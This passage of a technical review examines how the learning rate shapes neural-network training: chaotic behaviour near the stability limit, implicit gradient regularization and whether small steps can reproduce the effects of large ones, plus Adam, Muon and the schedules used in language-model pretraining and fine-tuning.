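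The main results also held for a standard ResNet-18 with momentum, weight decay and data augmentation. The boundary was harder to locate there because augmentation kept the network from fully fitting its training data at low learning rates. Starting in the best band, followed by a single drop in the rate, gave about 95% accuracy, similar to a conventional schedule. A higher initial rate could do as well if it fell gradually through the best band. The evidence comes from small image datasets and artificial data, so the width of this band may differ elsewhere.

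### Chaos near the upper limit

At the highest rates that still allow full-batch training to converge, the solution can become unpredictable even without gradient noise, as Liang and Montúfar proved for the product of two vectors u and v. For the loss ½(u·v − y)² and almost every starting point, their exact limit on the learning rate is:

the smaller of 1/|y| and 8/(S + √(S² − 16y(u·v − y)))

Here S is the sum of the squared initial lengths of u and v. If u and v are single numbers that start at 3 and 1, and the target is 1, this limit is 0.438. The initial sharpness λ₀ is 11.4, so 2/λ₀ is only 0.175.

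The boundary between convergence and failure is sharp, but close to it a small change in the learning rate can lead to a very different solution. From the same starting point, the final sharpness is:

| Learning rate | Final sharpness |
|---|---|
| 0.41 | 2.24 |
| 0.42 | 2.00 |
| 0.43 | 2.00 |
| 0.435 | 2.81 |
| 0.437 | 3.00 |

All these solutions have sharpness below 2/η, but sharpness does not fall steadily as the learning rate rises. Liang and Montúfar attribute the chaos to the update folding the parameter space, which can send distant starting points to the same place. Repeated folding mixes starting points that lead to different solutions.

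Without a penalty on large weights, the starting points from which training converges form a region with a smooth boundary, apart from a set of measure zero. Adding the penalty makes the boundary a fractal, so a tiny change in a starting point near it can decide whether training converges. In the simplest two-dimensional description of the problem, the boundary consists of three smaller copies of itself and has an estimated dimension of 1.249, compared with 1 for a smooth curve.

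When the weights are single numbers, the penalty leaves at most two solutions. At learning rates below about half the limit up to which convergence is guaranteed, training almost always reaches the solution closer to the starting point. Near the fractal boundary, it can reach either. The tendency of small steps to find a nearby solution can therefore disappear while training still converges.

Liang and Montúfar found similar behaviour in a three-layer ReLU network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 with squared loss. Over a range of large rates, the final sharpness stayed close to 2/η and changed smoothly with the rate. At still larger rates, it jumped among almost all values below 2/η. Changing the initial parameters also produced fractal patterns in the final loss and sharpness. The proofs cover only matrix factorization, with special starting points in the general case, so the evidence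 for ordinary networks is experimental.

The upper limit also depends on more than the curvature threshold. In a small network at a learning rate of 0.4, gradient descent diverged within a few steps, but a version of *Edge Flow* that moved the centre of the oscillation in four smaller steps stayed stable with the same threshold.

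## Whether small steps can reproduce the effects of large ones

Large steps might lead to solutions that small steps cannot reach at all, or they might just use less computation to get results that small steps could also produce. Many theorists expect the main difference to be computation, a belief that Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. It treats a practical network as a coarse approximation to an ideal, infinitely large one, much as a computer approximates a differential equation on a grid. Applied to the learning rate, it implies that lowering the rate and taking proportionately more steps should reduce the approximation error and improve the result. Finite steps would then save computation but usually make performance somewhat worse.

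Simon and colleagues admit that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise, but they say a finite-size effect would refute it if the effect had a general benefit that could not be achieved in any other way. Finding a task on which large learning rates work better is therefore not enough to refute it. On Double MNIST, for example, a large learning rate raised accuracy a great deal, but so did an ordinary L2 penalty on the weights.

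### The penalty hidden in a finite step

Over a time η, gradient flow moves the parameters by −η∇L + ½η²H∇L, ignoring terms of order η³, where H is the Hessian. A step of gradient descent lacks the part with H, because it holds the gradient fixed. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, asked what loss would make gradient flow land where gradient descent does. Its gradient needs an extra ½ηH∇L to cancel the unwanted part. Since the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, the modified loss is

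L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

To this order, gradient descent behaves as though the loss included a penalty on large gradients, an effect Barrett and Dherin call implicit gradient regularization. The penalty appears only when gradient descent is compared with gradient flow over the same time. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that a comparison with −η∇L would show no penalty, because that is exactly the step gradient descent takes.

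The quadratic loss ½λx² shows how far the approximation holds. The penalty raises the curvature from λ to λ(1 + ηλ/2), so over one step's worth of time the modified flow multiplies x by e^(−ηλ(1 + ηλ/2)):

| ηλ | Gradient flow | Flow on the modified loss | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.535 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.223 | 0.072 | −0.5 |
| 2.1 | 0.122 | 0.013 | −1.1 |

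When ηλ is 0.1, the correction removes almost all of the error. At 1.5, gradient descent jumps across the minimum, which a flow in one dimension cannot do. At 2.1, gradient descent diverges, while the modified flow converges even faster than it did at 1.5. Adding higher-order corrections does not solve this. An exact match would need an exponent of ln(1 − ηλ), and its series, −ηλ − (ηλ)²/2 − (ηλ)³/3 − …, has no finite sum once ηλ reaches 1, which is only half the stability threshold.

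The penalty also has trouble moving training between solutions. For the two-weight loss ½(1 − uv)², the squared gradient is 2L(u² + v²), so the penalty favours small u² + v², which means low sharpness. But it is proportional to the loss and fades as the error does. Starting from (4, 0.5), three methods end at very different places:

| Method | Final sharpness |
|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 15.88 |
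| Gradient flow with the penalty for η = 0.2 | 15.84 |
| Gradient descent at η = 0.2 | 2.23 |

Gradient descent goes through a catapult here, and the penalty reproduces almost none of it. From this starting point, even an arbitrarily strong penalty would lower the final sharpness only to about 15.8. In Barrett and Dherin's runs of this model, a very strong penalty led to the flattest region, but they started from weights that were closer to equal, such as 2.8 and 3.5. They also note that the penalty cannot help training escape a local minimum. The gradient is zero there, so the penalty is too, and every minimum of the original loss remains a minimum of the modified one.

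### Adding the penalty to small-step training

If implicit gradient regularization explains the benefit of a larger learning rate, adding the same penalty explicitly at a small rate should recover that benefit. Barrett and Dherin added an explicit penalty when training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and test accuracy rose by more than 12 percentage points. They present this as an initial demonstration.

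Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) ran a closer test in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They first derived the penalty for SGD that uses each example once per pass through the data. Averaged over all batch orders, SGD follows gradient flow on the modified loss from the earlier discussion of label noise, in which the average squared length of the batch gradient replaces ‖∇L‖². This penalizes both the full gradient, as before, and the disagreement between batch gradients. When batches are small, the disagreement makes up most of the penalty, and its contribution is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

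They trained a small Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 passes in batches of 32, with a constant learning rate and no momentum. At a rate of 1/512, adding the penalty gave clearly higher test accuracy late in training. The best penalty strength, written in place of η in the formula, was 1/64. The best learning rate without an explicit penalty was also 1/64. The penalty changed which learning rates worked best, too:

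| Loss | Best rate for training accuracy | Best rate for test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/1,024 | 1/64 |
| With a penalty of strength 1/64 | 1/256 | 1/256 |

Without the penalty, the best learning rate for new images was 16 times the best rate for fitting the training images, but with the penalty the two rates were equal. This is good evidence that small steps can recover much of the benefit of moderately large ones in this network.

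The theory explains the match less well than it seems to, because its derivation assumes that the learning rate multiplied by the number of batches per pass is small. With 50,000 images in batches of 32, that product is about 3 at a rate of 1/512 and 24 at 1/64. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. They also say that their analysis misses the oscillation near instability, and leave open whether it contributes to the benefit in some networks.

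### Full-batch training with the penalty

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, used the same penalty to replace mini-batches. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the whole training set in every step, adding one change at a time:

| Training | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
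| Full batch, same schedule | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer, with a peak learning rate of 0.4 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Also limiting the gradient's length to 0.25 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Also adding the penalty, with a peak rate of 0.8 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The low figure in the second row is partly due to unfinished training, since that run took 1/390 as many steps as SGD. The gap that remained after limiting the gradient is more informative, because the training loss was by then similar to SGD's but the error was still about 6%, compared with 4% for SGD. Adding the penalty, calculated on fixed blocks of 32 images, closed this gap. Adding it to SGD made little difference (95.81% accuracy), as we would expect if SGD already has the same bias.

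These runs still used randomly altered copies of the images. When Geiping and colleagues replaced those copies with a fixed dataset ten times the original size, full-batch training reached 95.11% without any randomness, and SGD on the same data reached 95.20%.

Gradient noise is therefore unnecessary for good accuracy on this task. But the experiment provides little evidence about small steps, because the full-batch runs used higher peak learning rates than SGD's 0.1 and still had loss spikes typical of the edge of stability. The larger rate also contributed to the result, since doubling the peak rate from 0.4 to 0.8 with the penalty raised accuracy from 94.97% to 95.68%. Without the penalty, doubling it lowered accuracy slightly.

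### Noise without large steps

The opposite substitution keeps the noise of a large learning rate but takes small steps. Smith and colleagues did this by taking n small steps on each batch before drawing the next. Sixteen steps of size η/16 on one batch move the parameters about as far as a single step of size η, and to first order they have the same noise. In a larger Wide ResNet, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with one step per batch to 88.8% with sixteen, even though the sixteen-step runs made 16 times as many updates. Taking many steps on a batch also lowered the largest stable step size, which limited the strength of the implicit penalty.

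Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich (2022), in *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, likewise increased the noise in neural-network training without raising the learning rate. They found that the extra noise did not reproduce the effect of large steps, and they offer two possible reasons.

A large step can make a sharp minimum impossible to stay in. For example, a broad bowl of curvature 1 might have a small dip of curvature 10 in its side, far from the bottom. At learning rates below 0.2, gradient descent can settle in the dip. Between 0.2 and 1, it is unstable in the dip but stable in the bowl, so it leaves the dip and continues to the bottom. Mohtashami and colleagues prove a general version of this result for full-batch gradient descent from random starting points. They also construct a case in which a large rate guarantees reaching the better minimum but a small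 rate does not, however strong the noise.

The other reason is that large steps can jump over a region that a continuous path would have to pass through. Mohtashami and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability of missing a bad region. The bound rises with the learning rate and falls with the region's size. They argue that a penalty such as Barrett and Dherin's cannot reproduce this effect, because the region can have any shape.

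They also placed a neural network near a minimum that it would converge to with a small learning rate, and a large rate made it escape. They do not claim that neural networks satisfy the conditions of their theorems, or address whether the minima that large steps reach generalize better.

In the experiment by Li, Malladi and Arora described earlier, smaller steps with amplified noise matched SGD's accuracy at a moderate learning rate and batch size, but not at much larger ones. Noise can therefore replace large steps in some settings, but not in general.

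### Does a curvature penalty count?

Simon and colleagues say the penalty on gradients appears weaker than another effect of large steps, in which oscillation pushes the network towards lower curvature. The central flow is a differential equation that includes this second effect, and a computer can follow it in arbitrarily small steps.

The central flow also captures some of the changes in a network's features. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel at the Edge of Stability* (2025) measured how well the kernel aligned with the correct labels in a fully connected network, a VGG-11 and a ResNet-20. The central flow roughly matched the alignment under gradient descent. The alignment was lower when the researchers switched to gradient flow partway through training.

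Whether this counts as reproducing the effect with small steps depends on the question. It does not count if we want to know whether lowering the learning rate in ordinary training would give the same solution, because the equation still contains the large learning rate η through the sharpness limit 2/η. It should count for the Discretization Hypothesis, because the test allows any other way of getting the benefit, and a rule such as "keep the sharpness below 200" makes sense without mentioning a learning rate. The test must still restrict which methods are allowed. A small-step method that retraced the recorded path of a large-step run could reproduce anything, so nothing could refute the hypothesis if we accepted such a method.

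On this reading, large steps limit curvature with less computation than the alternatives. Smith and colleagues report that differentiating their penalty takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary training, and central flows are practical only for small networks. This agrees with the part of the hypothesis about saving computation. It fits less well with the expectation that finite steps make performance worse, since the small-step method needs an extra term to match the performance of large steps.

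The substitution also has gaps. At larger learning rates, where the central flow is less accurate, Cohen and colleagues found that even the network's output on a single test example differed slightly but visibly from its output under gradient descent. The flow cannot start above the stability threshold, so it does not cover the catapult from (4, 0.5), where the sharpness is about 17 and the stability threshold is 10. The threshold neurons that Ahn and colleagues studied may count against the hypothesis, but their experiments compared learning rates and did not test whether a curvature penalty at a small rate would produce the same threshold.

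### Logistic regression as a control

Logistic regression on separable data is a useful control because large and small steps usually reach the same classifier eventually. Any lasting advantage of large steps in this setting must therefore be speed.

The margin γ is the widest gap by which a flat boundary can separate the classes. If the sign of every input in the negative class is reversed, each gradient step adds a positive multiple of every input to the weights. Each of these inputs has a component of at least γ in the maximum-margin direction, so every step moves the weights in that direction, even if it overshoots in others. If the current weights misclassify any example, the next step moves them at least ηγ/(2n) in the maximum-margin direction, where η is the learning rate and n is the number of examples.

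Overshooting does not cause divergence, because the sharpness falls with the loss. Wu and colleagues point out that the sharpness never exceeds the loss when inputs have length at most 1. Once the loss is below 1/η, the sharpness is therefore at most half the stability threshold of 2/η, and the loss falls at every later step.

Suppose a model starts from zero weights and trains on two examples whose signed inputs are (0.2, 0.9) and (0.2, −0.3). At a learning rate of 100, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.29 on the first step and falls to 0.019 on the second. At a rate of 1, it takes about 1,400 steps to reach 0.019. The weights at that point are almost the same, about (19.2, 1.1) with large steps and (19.2, 0.9) with small ones, and both are close to the maximum-margin direction, (1, 0). The large steps are also faster in flow time, needing 200 units compared with about 1,400.

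*Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026) cites a 2023 proof that gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction at any constant learning rate, if the data are separable and meet a non-degeneracy condition. But this result concerns only the limit. Tarmoun and colleagues show that if the examples closest to the boundary do not span all the directions in the data, large steps can leave the weights with a component in other directions, and can even amplify it. This component can still affect the classifier when training stops, because the weights grow only logarithmically once training is stable.

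### How much faster large steps are

In 2024 Jingfeng Wu and co-workers proved that the unstable phase lasts at most order η steps, after which the loss falls roughly as 1/(ηt), where t counts the stable steps. With a budget of T steps, we can choose η in proportion to T, spend up to half the budget on the unstable phase, and finish with a loss of order 1/T², ignoring logarithms. They also constructed a dataset on which the loss is at least of order 1/T if it must fall at every step. For 1,000 steps, ignoring constants, 1/T² is a millionth and 1/T is a thousandth.

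Small steps can get a similar speed-up with Nesterov's momentum method, which also achieves a rate of about 1/T². The speed-up from large steps therefore would not refute the Discretization Hypothesis.

Adding an L2 penalty makes the control stricter, because the loss then has a single minimum and every run that converges to it gives the same classifier. Wu and colleagues report that, when the penalty is weak enough, a large learning rate reduces the number of steps from order κ to order √κ, where κ is 1 divided by the strength of the penalty. For κ = 10,000, that is from about 10,000 steps to about 100, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

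Gong and Li proved that with η = 1/ε, training reaches a loss of ε in a number of steps proportional to a power of ln(1/ε), which for very small ε is far fewer than the older bound of about 1/√ε. The exponent depends on the margin and on how many independent directions the data have. With a margin of 0.1 and ten directions, it is 37, and ignoring constants, the new bound is lower than the old one only when ε is below about 10⁻¹⁹⁶. Gong and Li do not know whether the exponent is the best possible, so actual training may be much faster than the bound. With only two independent directions, the exponent is zero and the number of steps does not depend on ε.

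*SGD with Large Learning Rates* (Emmanouilidis, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the 1/T² rate to SGD with cross-entropy loss on separable data. Mini-batch noise could in principle return training to the unstable phase, but the noise shrinks along with the loss. The paper proves that once the loss is low enough, SGD stays stable for all later steps with high probability.

Their proof also covers two-layer networks with fixed output weights, but only if the activation function is close to linear. Its slope must stay between 1/(1 + γ) and 1, which for a margin γ of 0.1 means between about 0.91 and 1. This excludes ordinary ReLU, whose slope is zero for negative inputs. The result therefore shows that the speed-up still occurs with random batches and a mild nonlinearity, but not whether large steps would still lead to the same solution as small ones in a network that learns substantially new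 features.

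## Learning rates in language-model training

Most of the theory so far concerns networks that see each example many times and can fit their training data exactly. Large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), see most of their text only once or a few times. In one experiment from *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters on two trillion tokens, or roughly 2,000 tokens per parameter.

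No model of that size can memorize so much text, and the next word is often uncertain, so the cross-entropy loss stays well above zero. Gradient noise therefore persists, and the curvature does not fade as it does in a classifier that becomes confident about every example. Because the loss is computed on fresh text, it also measures performance on new data. The learning rate therefore matters more for how quickly it lowers the loss, and how well the model learns later in training, than for which perfect fit it selects.

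Language-model training also rarely uses plain SGD at a constant learning rate. It uses adaptive optimizers, and the learning rate rises from near zero during warmup, then usually decays.

### Adam and preconditioned sharpness

Adam, the standard adaptive optimizer, keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient g and another of its square:

m → β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

ν → β₂ν + (1 − β₂)g²

Adam changes each parameter by −ηm/(√ν + ε), where η is the learning rate, m and ν are running averages of the gradient and its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Parameters with large gradients therefore get a smaller multiplier. The values √ν + ε are the diagonal entries of a diagonal matrix P, called the preconditioner. Dividing by P has the same effect as rescaling the axes of parameter space, which changes the Hessian H to P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2). The largest eigenvalue of this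 matrix is the preconditioned sharpness. If two parameters have curvatures of 100 and 1, and their entries in P are 10 and 0.1, both have a preconditioned curvature of 10.

To find the stability threshold, hold P fixed and let x be the error in a direction with preconditioned curvature λ. The gradient is λx, and ηm is the difference between consecutive errors, so we can eliminate m:

xₜ₊₁ = [1 + β₁ − η(1 − β₁)λ]xₜ − β₁xₜ₋₁

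Trying xₜ = rᵗ gives a quadratic equation for r whose two roots multiply to β₁. Since β₁ is below 1, a pair of complex roots always shrinks the error. For positive λ, growth begins only when a real root passes −1. Setting r = −1 gives η(1 − β₁)λ = 2 + 2β₁, so the threshold is

λ = (2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)η)

At the usual β₁ = 0.9, this is 38/η, or 19 times the threshold for plain gradient descent. At this threshold, the gradient changes sign at every step, so averaging leaves only 1/19 of it. The earlier threshold for Polyak momentum has no factor of 1 − β₁ because that method adds up gradients without averaging them.

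Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* that this calculation still applies to real Adam, which keeps changing P. In several image classifiers trained with full batches, preconditioned sharpness rose to about 38/η and stayed there, except in some runs at extremely small rates. Mini-batch training behaved similarly, especially with large batches.

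But the ordinary sharpness usually kept rising. If the curvature in one direction doubles from 100 to 200 and the typical gradient doubles from 10 to 20, the preconditioned curvature stays at 10. When Cohen and colleagues froze the preconditioner, the ordinary sharpness largely stopped rising, which is good evidence that adapting the preconditioner allows the rise. A large learning rate therefore does less to keep Adam out of sharp regions than it does for gradient descent, so the stability argument for flat minima is weaker for Adam.

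*A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that the higher threshold and the adapting preconditioner together explain why Adam tolerates such a wide range of settings. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) instead identifies the quantity that determines stability as "active curvature", the curvature in directions that carry gradient.

### Muon needs a different measure

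Muon, an optimizer increasingly common in language-model training, updates each weight matrix as a whole. If the gradient's singular value decomposition is UΣVᵀ, Muon steps along UVᵀ, so strong and weak directions in the gradient get steps of equal size. Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) found in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* that Muon stayed stable on CIFAR-10 above the threshold that limits Adam.

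This may be because preconditioned sharpness is the wrong measure for Muon. Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, define a generalized sharpness, the largest value of

dᵀHd / ‖d‖²

over all directions d, using the same measure of length ‖d‖ as the optimizer. Ordinary length gives ordinary sharpness. For the method underlying Muon, length is the largest singular value of the weight change. In small networks trained with full batches, generalized sharpness rose to 2/η or slightly above and stayed there. These experiments left out Muon's momentum, so they do not fully explain the result of Čović and colleagues.

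In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to language models with up to a billion parameters, mostly trained without momentum. In a model with 130 million parameters, generalized sharpness again approached the threshold of 2/η. On a one-parameter quadratic at the threshold, each step exactly reverses the last, so the cosine between consecutive steps is −1. In the language model, the median cosine was between −0.05 and −0.03, so consecutive steps were almost perpendicular. With momentum of 0.95, the median was 0.71. A network near the threshold is therefore not necessarily jumping back and forth as a whole.

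### Does pretraining reach the edge of stability?

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, studied models with up to 787 million parameters. At points during pretraining, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and simulated training on it at learning rates near the actual one. In one example, after they removed the effect of negative curvature, training was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual rate but diverged at 1.2 times, so the actual rate was close to the stability limit.

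They found the edge of stability in many runs but not all. It disappeared when the learning rate became small enough, for example after decay, and when the batch size was below a threshold. That threshold rose with the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches bring diminishing returns. In the image classifiers that Andreyev and Beneventano studied, Batch Sharpness reached 2/η at every batch size. The two studies used different definitions of the edge, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

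Negative curvature caused a separate problem for the quadratic approximation. In a direction with curvature −c, each step multiplies the error by 1 + ηc, so the approximation diverges at any learning rate, even one far below the usual threshold, while real training stays stable. Cai and colleagues observed this throughout their pretraining runs.

### Warmup and the early fall in sharpness

*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides pretraining into an early phase in which sharpness falls and a later phase governed by noise. The main experiments used AdamW, which adds weight decay to Adam, on LLaMA-2 models with 93 and 170 million parameters. The paper also checks for the early fall in sharpness in models with up to 530 million parameters.

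Ordinary sharpness jumped after the first update, then fell steeply. When warmup lasted only 16 steps, the loss spiked and stalled around the end of warmup, and higher peak rates caused larger spikes. Switching to Muon or using smaller batches did not prevent this. The best warmup length grew in proportion to the peak rate between about 0.0005 and 0.004, but stayed at 1,024 steps when the peak doubled again to 0.008.

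*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) helps reconcile this early fall with progressive sharpening. In small GPT-style models, preconditioned sharpness fell during warmup, stayed near the stability threshold while the learning rate was constant, and rose during decay. The threshold falls as the learning rate rises, so warmup can push sharpness down. Zhou and colleagues used the same peak rate for both models in their main sharpness measurements, so those measurements do not separate this effect from a fall that would happen anyway.

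Kalra and colleagues measured curvature in larger models using critical sharpness, which is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next update would raise the loss. Computing it takes only five or six evaluations of the loss. Curvature rose in OLMo-2, a public model with seven billion parameters, during pretraining on four trillion tokens. But the learning rate was decaying, which lets curvature rise further before training becomes unstable, so this is weaker evidence that curvature rises at a constant learning rate.

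### Decay as noise reduction

In the later phase, lowering the learning rate η and raising the batch size B both reduce the noise level η/B. Zhou and colleagues compared four changes, all made after 10 billion tokens:

| Change | New η/B relative to the old | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate ÷ 16 | 1/16 | nearly identical to the next two |
| Batch size × 16 | 1/16 | nearly identical |
| Learning rate ÷ 4 and batch size × 4 | 1/16 | nearly identical |
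| Learning rate ÷ 4 | 1/4 | clearly different |

This supports the linear scaling rule, which is surprising for AdamW. Under the square-root rule for adaptive optimizers, a 16-fold larger batch should have matched a fourfold lower learning rate, but it did not.

Their theory predicts that noise makes training trade a lower loss for a wider basin. If τ is the noise level, training favours basins with a low value of

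loss + (τ/2) log det H

For example, if one basin's loss is 0.1 lower than another's but its log det H is 20 higher, training is more likely to end in it only when τ is below 0.01. The theory assumes very small steps and a special form of noise. In the experiments, small batches did lead to wider basins and large batches to lower loss after 20,480 steps. But the largest batches used 16 times as much text as the smallest, so less noise does not account for the whole difference in loss.

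A high learning rate before decay can lower the final loss even if it raises the loss at first. Chen and colleagues copied their 130-million-parameter model partway through training and continued training the copies at different rates. In the copy whose rate they doubled, the average step at first raised the loss, but after the planned decay this copy had a lower validation loss than the others.

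### Peak rate, feature rank and later learning

Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MobileLLM-R1*, found that the pretraining rate can affect later learning even when benchmark scores after pretraining are similar. They pretrained a small language model for 500,000 steps, about one trillion tokens, at four peak rates. Each run then went through mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%:

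| Peak rate | Final pretraining rate | MMLU after pretraining | Feature rank (RankMe) | MMLU after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.00004 | 27.50 | 7.81 | 27.55 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 26.87 | 14.22 | 29.02 |
| 0.002 | 0.0002 | 27.67 | 20.19 | 33.95 |
| 0.004 | 0.0004 | 27.92 | 21.98 | 36.31 |

All four models scored close to chance after pretraining, so their similar scores do not show that they had learned equally well. The runs also had the same number of steps, and the low-rate runs may have needed more.

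RankMe is the effective rank of the model's output embeddings, the vectors it computes from its input. Two equal singular values give a score of 2, while two in a ratio of 9 to 1 give 1.4. Larger learning rates raised this rank, although they usually lowered the rank measured in the experiments on sparse and low-rank solutions.

The earlier work measured different quantities, either the Jacobian or the number of independent neurons, under different training conditions. In a trillion tokens of text, many of the weak components that noise suppresses are probably worth learning. Unfinished training could also explain the low rank at small rates, because networks often learn components one after another. Either way, the table is evidence against a general claim that large rates produce low-rank features. Zhao and colleagues call the study preliminary.

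### Pretraining without decay

The MobileLLM-R1 runs with higher peak learning rates also had higher final rates, so the benefit could come from either. The highest-rate run ended at 0.0004, which was the peak of the lowest-rate run.

Yano and colleagues isolated decay by using a peak of 0.0003 in every run. They trained models with one and eight billion parameters, either keeping the rate constant after warmup or lowering it to zero or a tenth of the peak. Supervised fine-tuning then trained each model on example instructions and responses, with the fine-tuning rate tuned separately for each. This table compares the constant rate with the best decaying schedule on each measure:

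| Model size | Pretraining validation loss | Benchmark average after pretraining | Benchmark average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.071 higher | 1.7 points lower | 0.3 points higher |
| 8 billion | 0.127 higher | 0.8 points lower | 1.1 points higher |

Models pretrained at a constant rate performed worse before fine-tuning but better afterwards. The gains are small, but they also appeared in the one-billion-parameter model trained on two trillion tokens and in runs with mid-training. For models pretrained at a constant rate, decaying the rate to zero during mid-training, rather than keeping it constant, lowered the score after fine-tuning by 0.8 points in the smaller model and 2.5 points in the larger one.

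Yano and colleagues attribute the benefit to flatness. In the one-billion-parameter model, decay led to a Hessian trace (the sum of its eigenvalues) two to three times as high as a constant rate did, and schedules with a higher trace tended to score lower after fine-tuning. The correlation was −0.71, but across only a few schedules. Fine-tuning at a lower rate might instead explain the benefit, by supplying the noise reduction that the constant-rate model had missed.

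These results do not establish whether a higher peak also helps later learning. An experiment that varied the peak while ending every run at the same rate would separate the two effects.

### Fine-tuning, forgetting and quantization

The learning rate during fine-tuning affects how much a model keeps from pretraining. Kalra and colleagues measured the largest step in the fine-tuning direction that did not raise the pretraining loss. Rates above this limit worked better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while rates below it worked better on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects. Mixing more pretraining data into fine-tuning raised the limit. The best rate therefore depends on how much knowledge from pretraining the new task needs, as in the earlier diagonal-network model of forgetting.

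Curvature should also affect quantization, which rounds weights to fewer possible values to save memory. Zhao and colleagues, for example, used 4-bit weights to run their models on a phone. If the allowed values are a distance Δ apart, rounding errors have a variance of about Δ²/12. For independent errors and a roughly quadratic loss, the average increase in loss is

Tr(H)Δ²/24

where Tr(H) is the Hessian trace. A trace two to three times as high would make the same rounding two to three times as costly, so decay could make a model more sensitive to quantization. This is a prediction from the curvature measurements of Yano and colleagues, not a measured effect of quantization. It may fail for coarse rounding, which can move weights too far for the quadratic approximation to hold. A decayed model also starts with a lower loss, so it could still be better after rounding.
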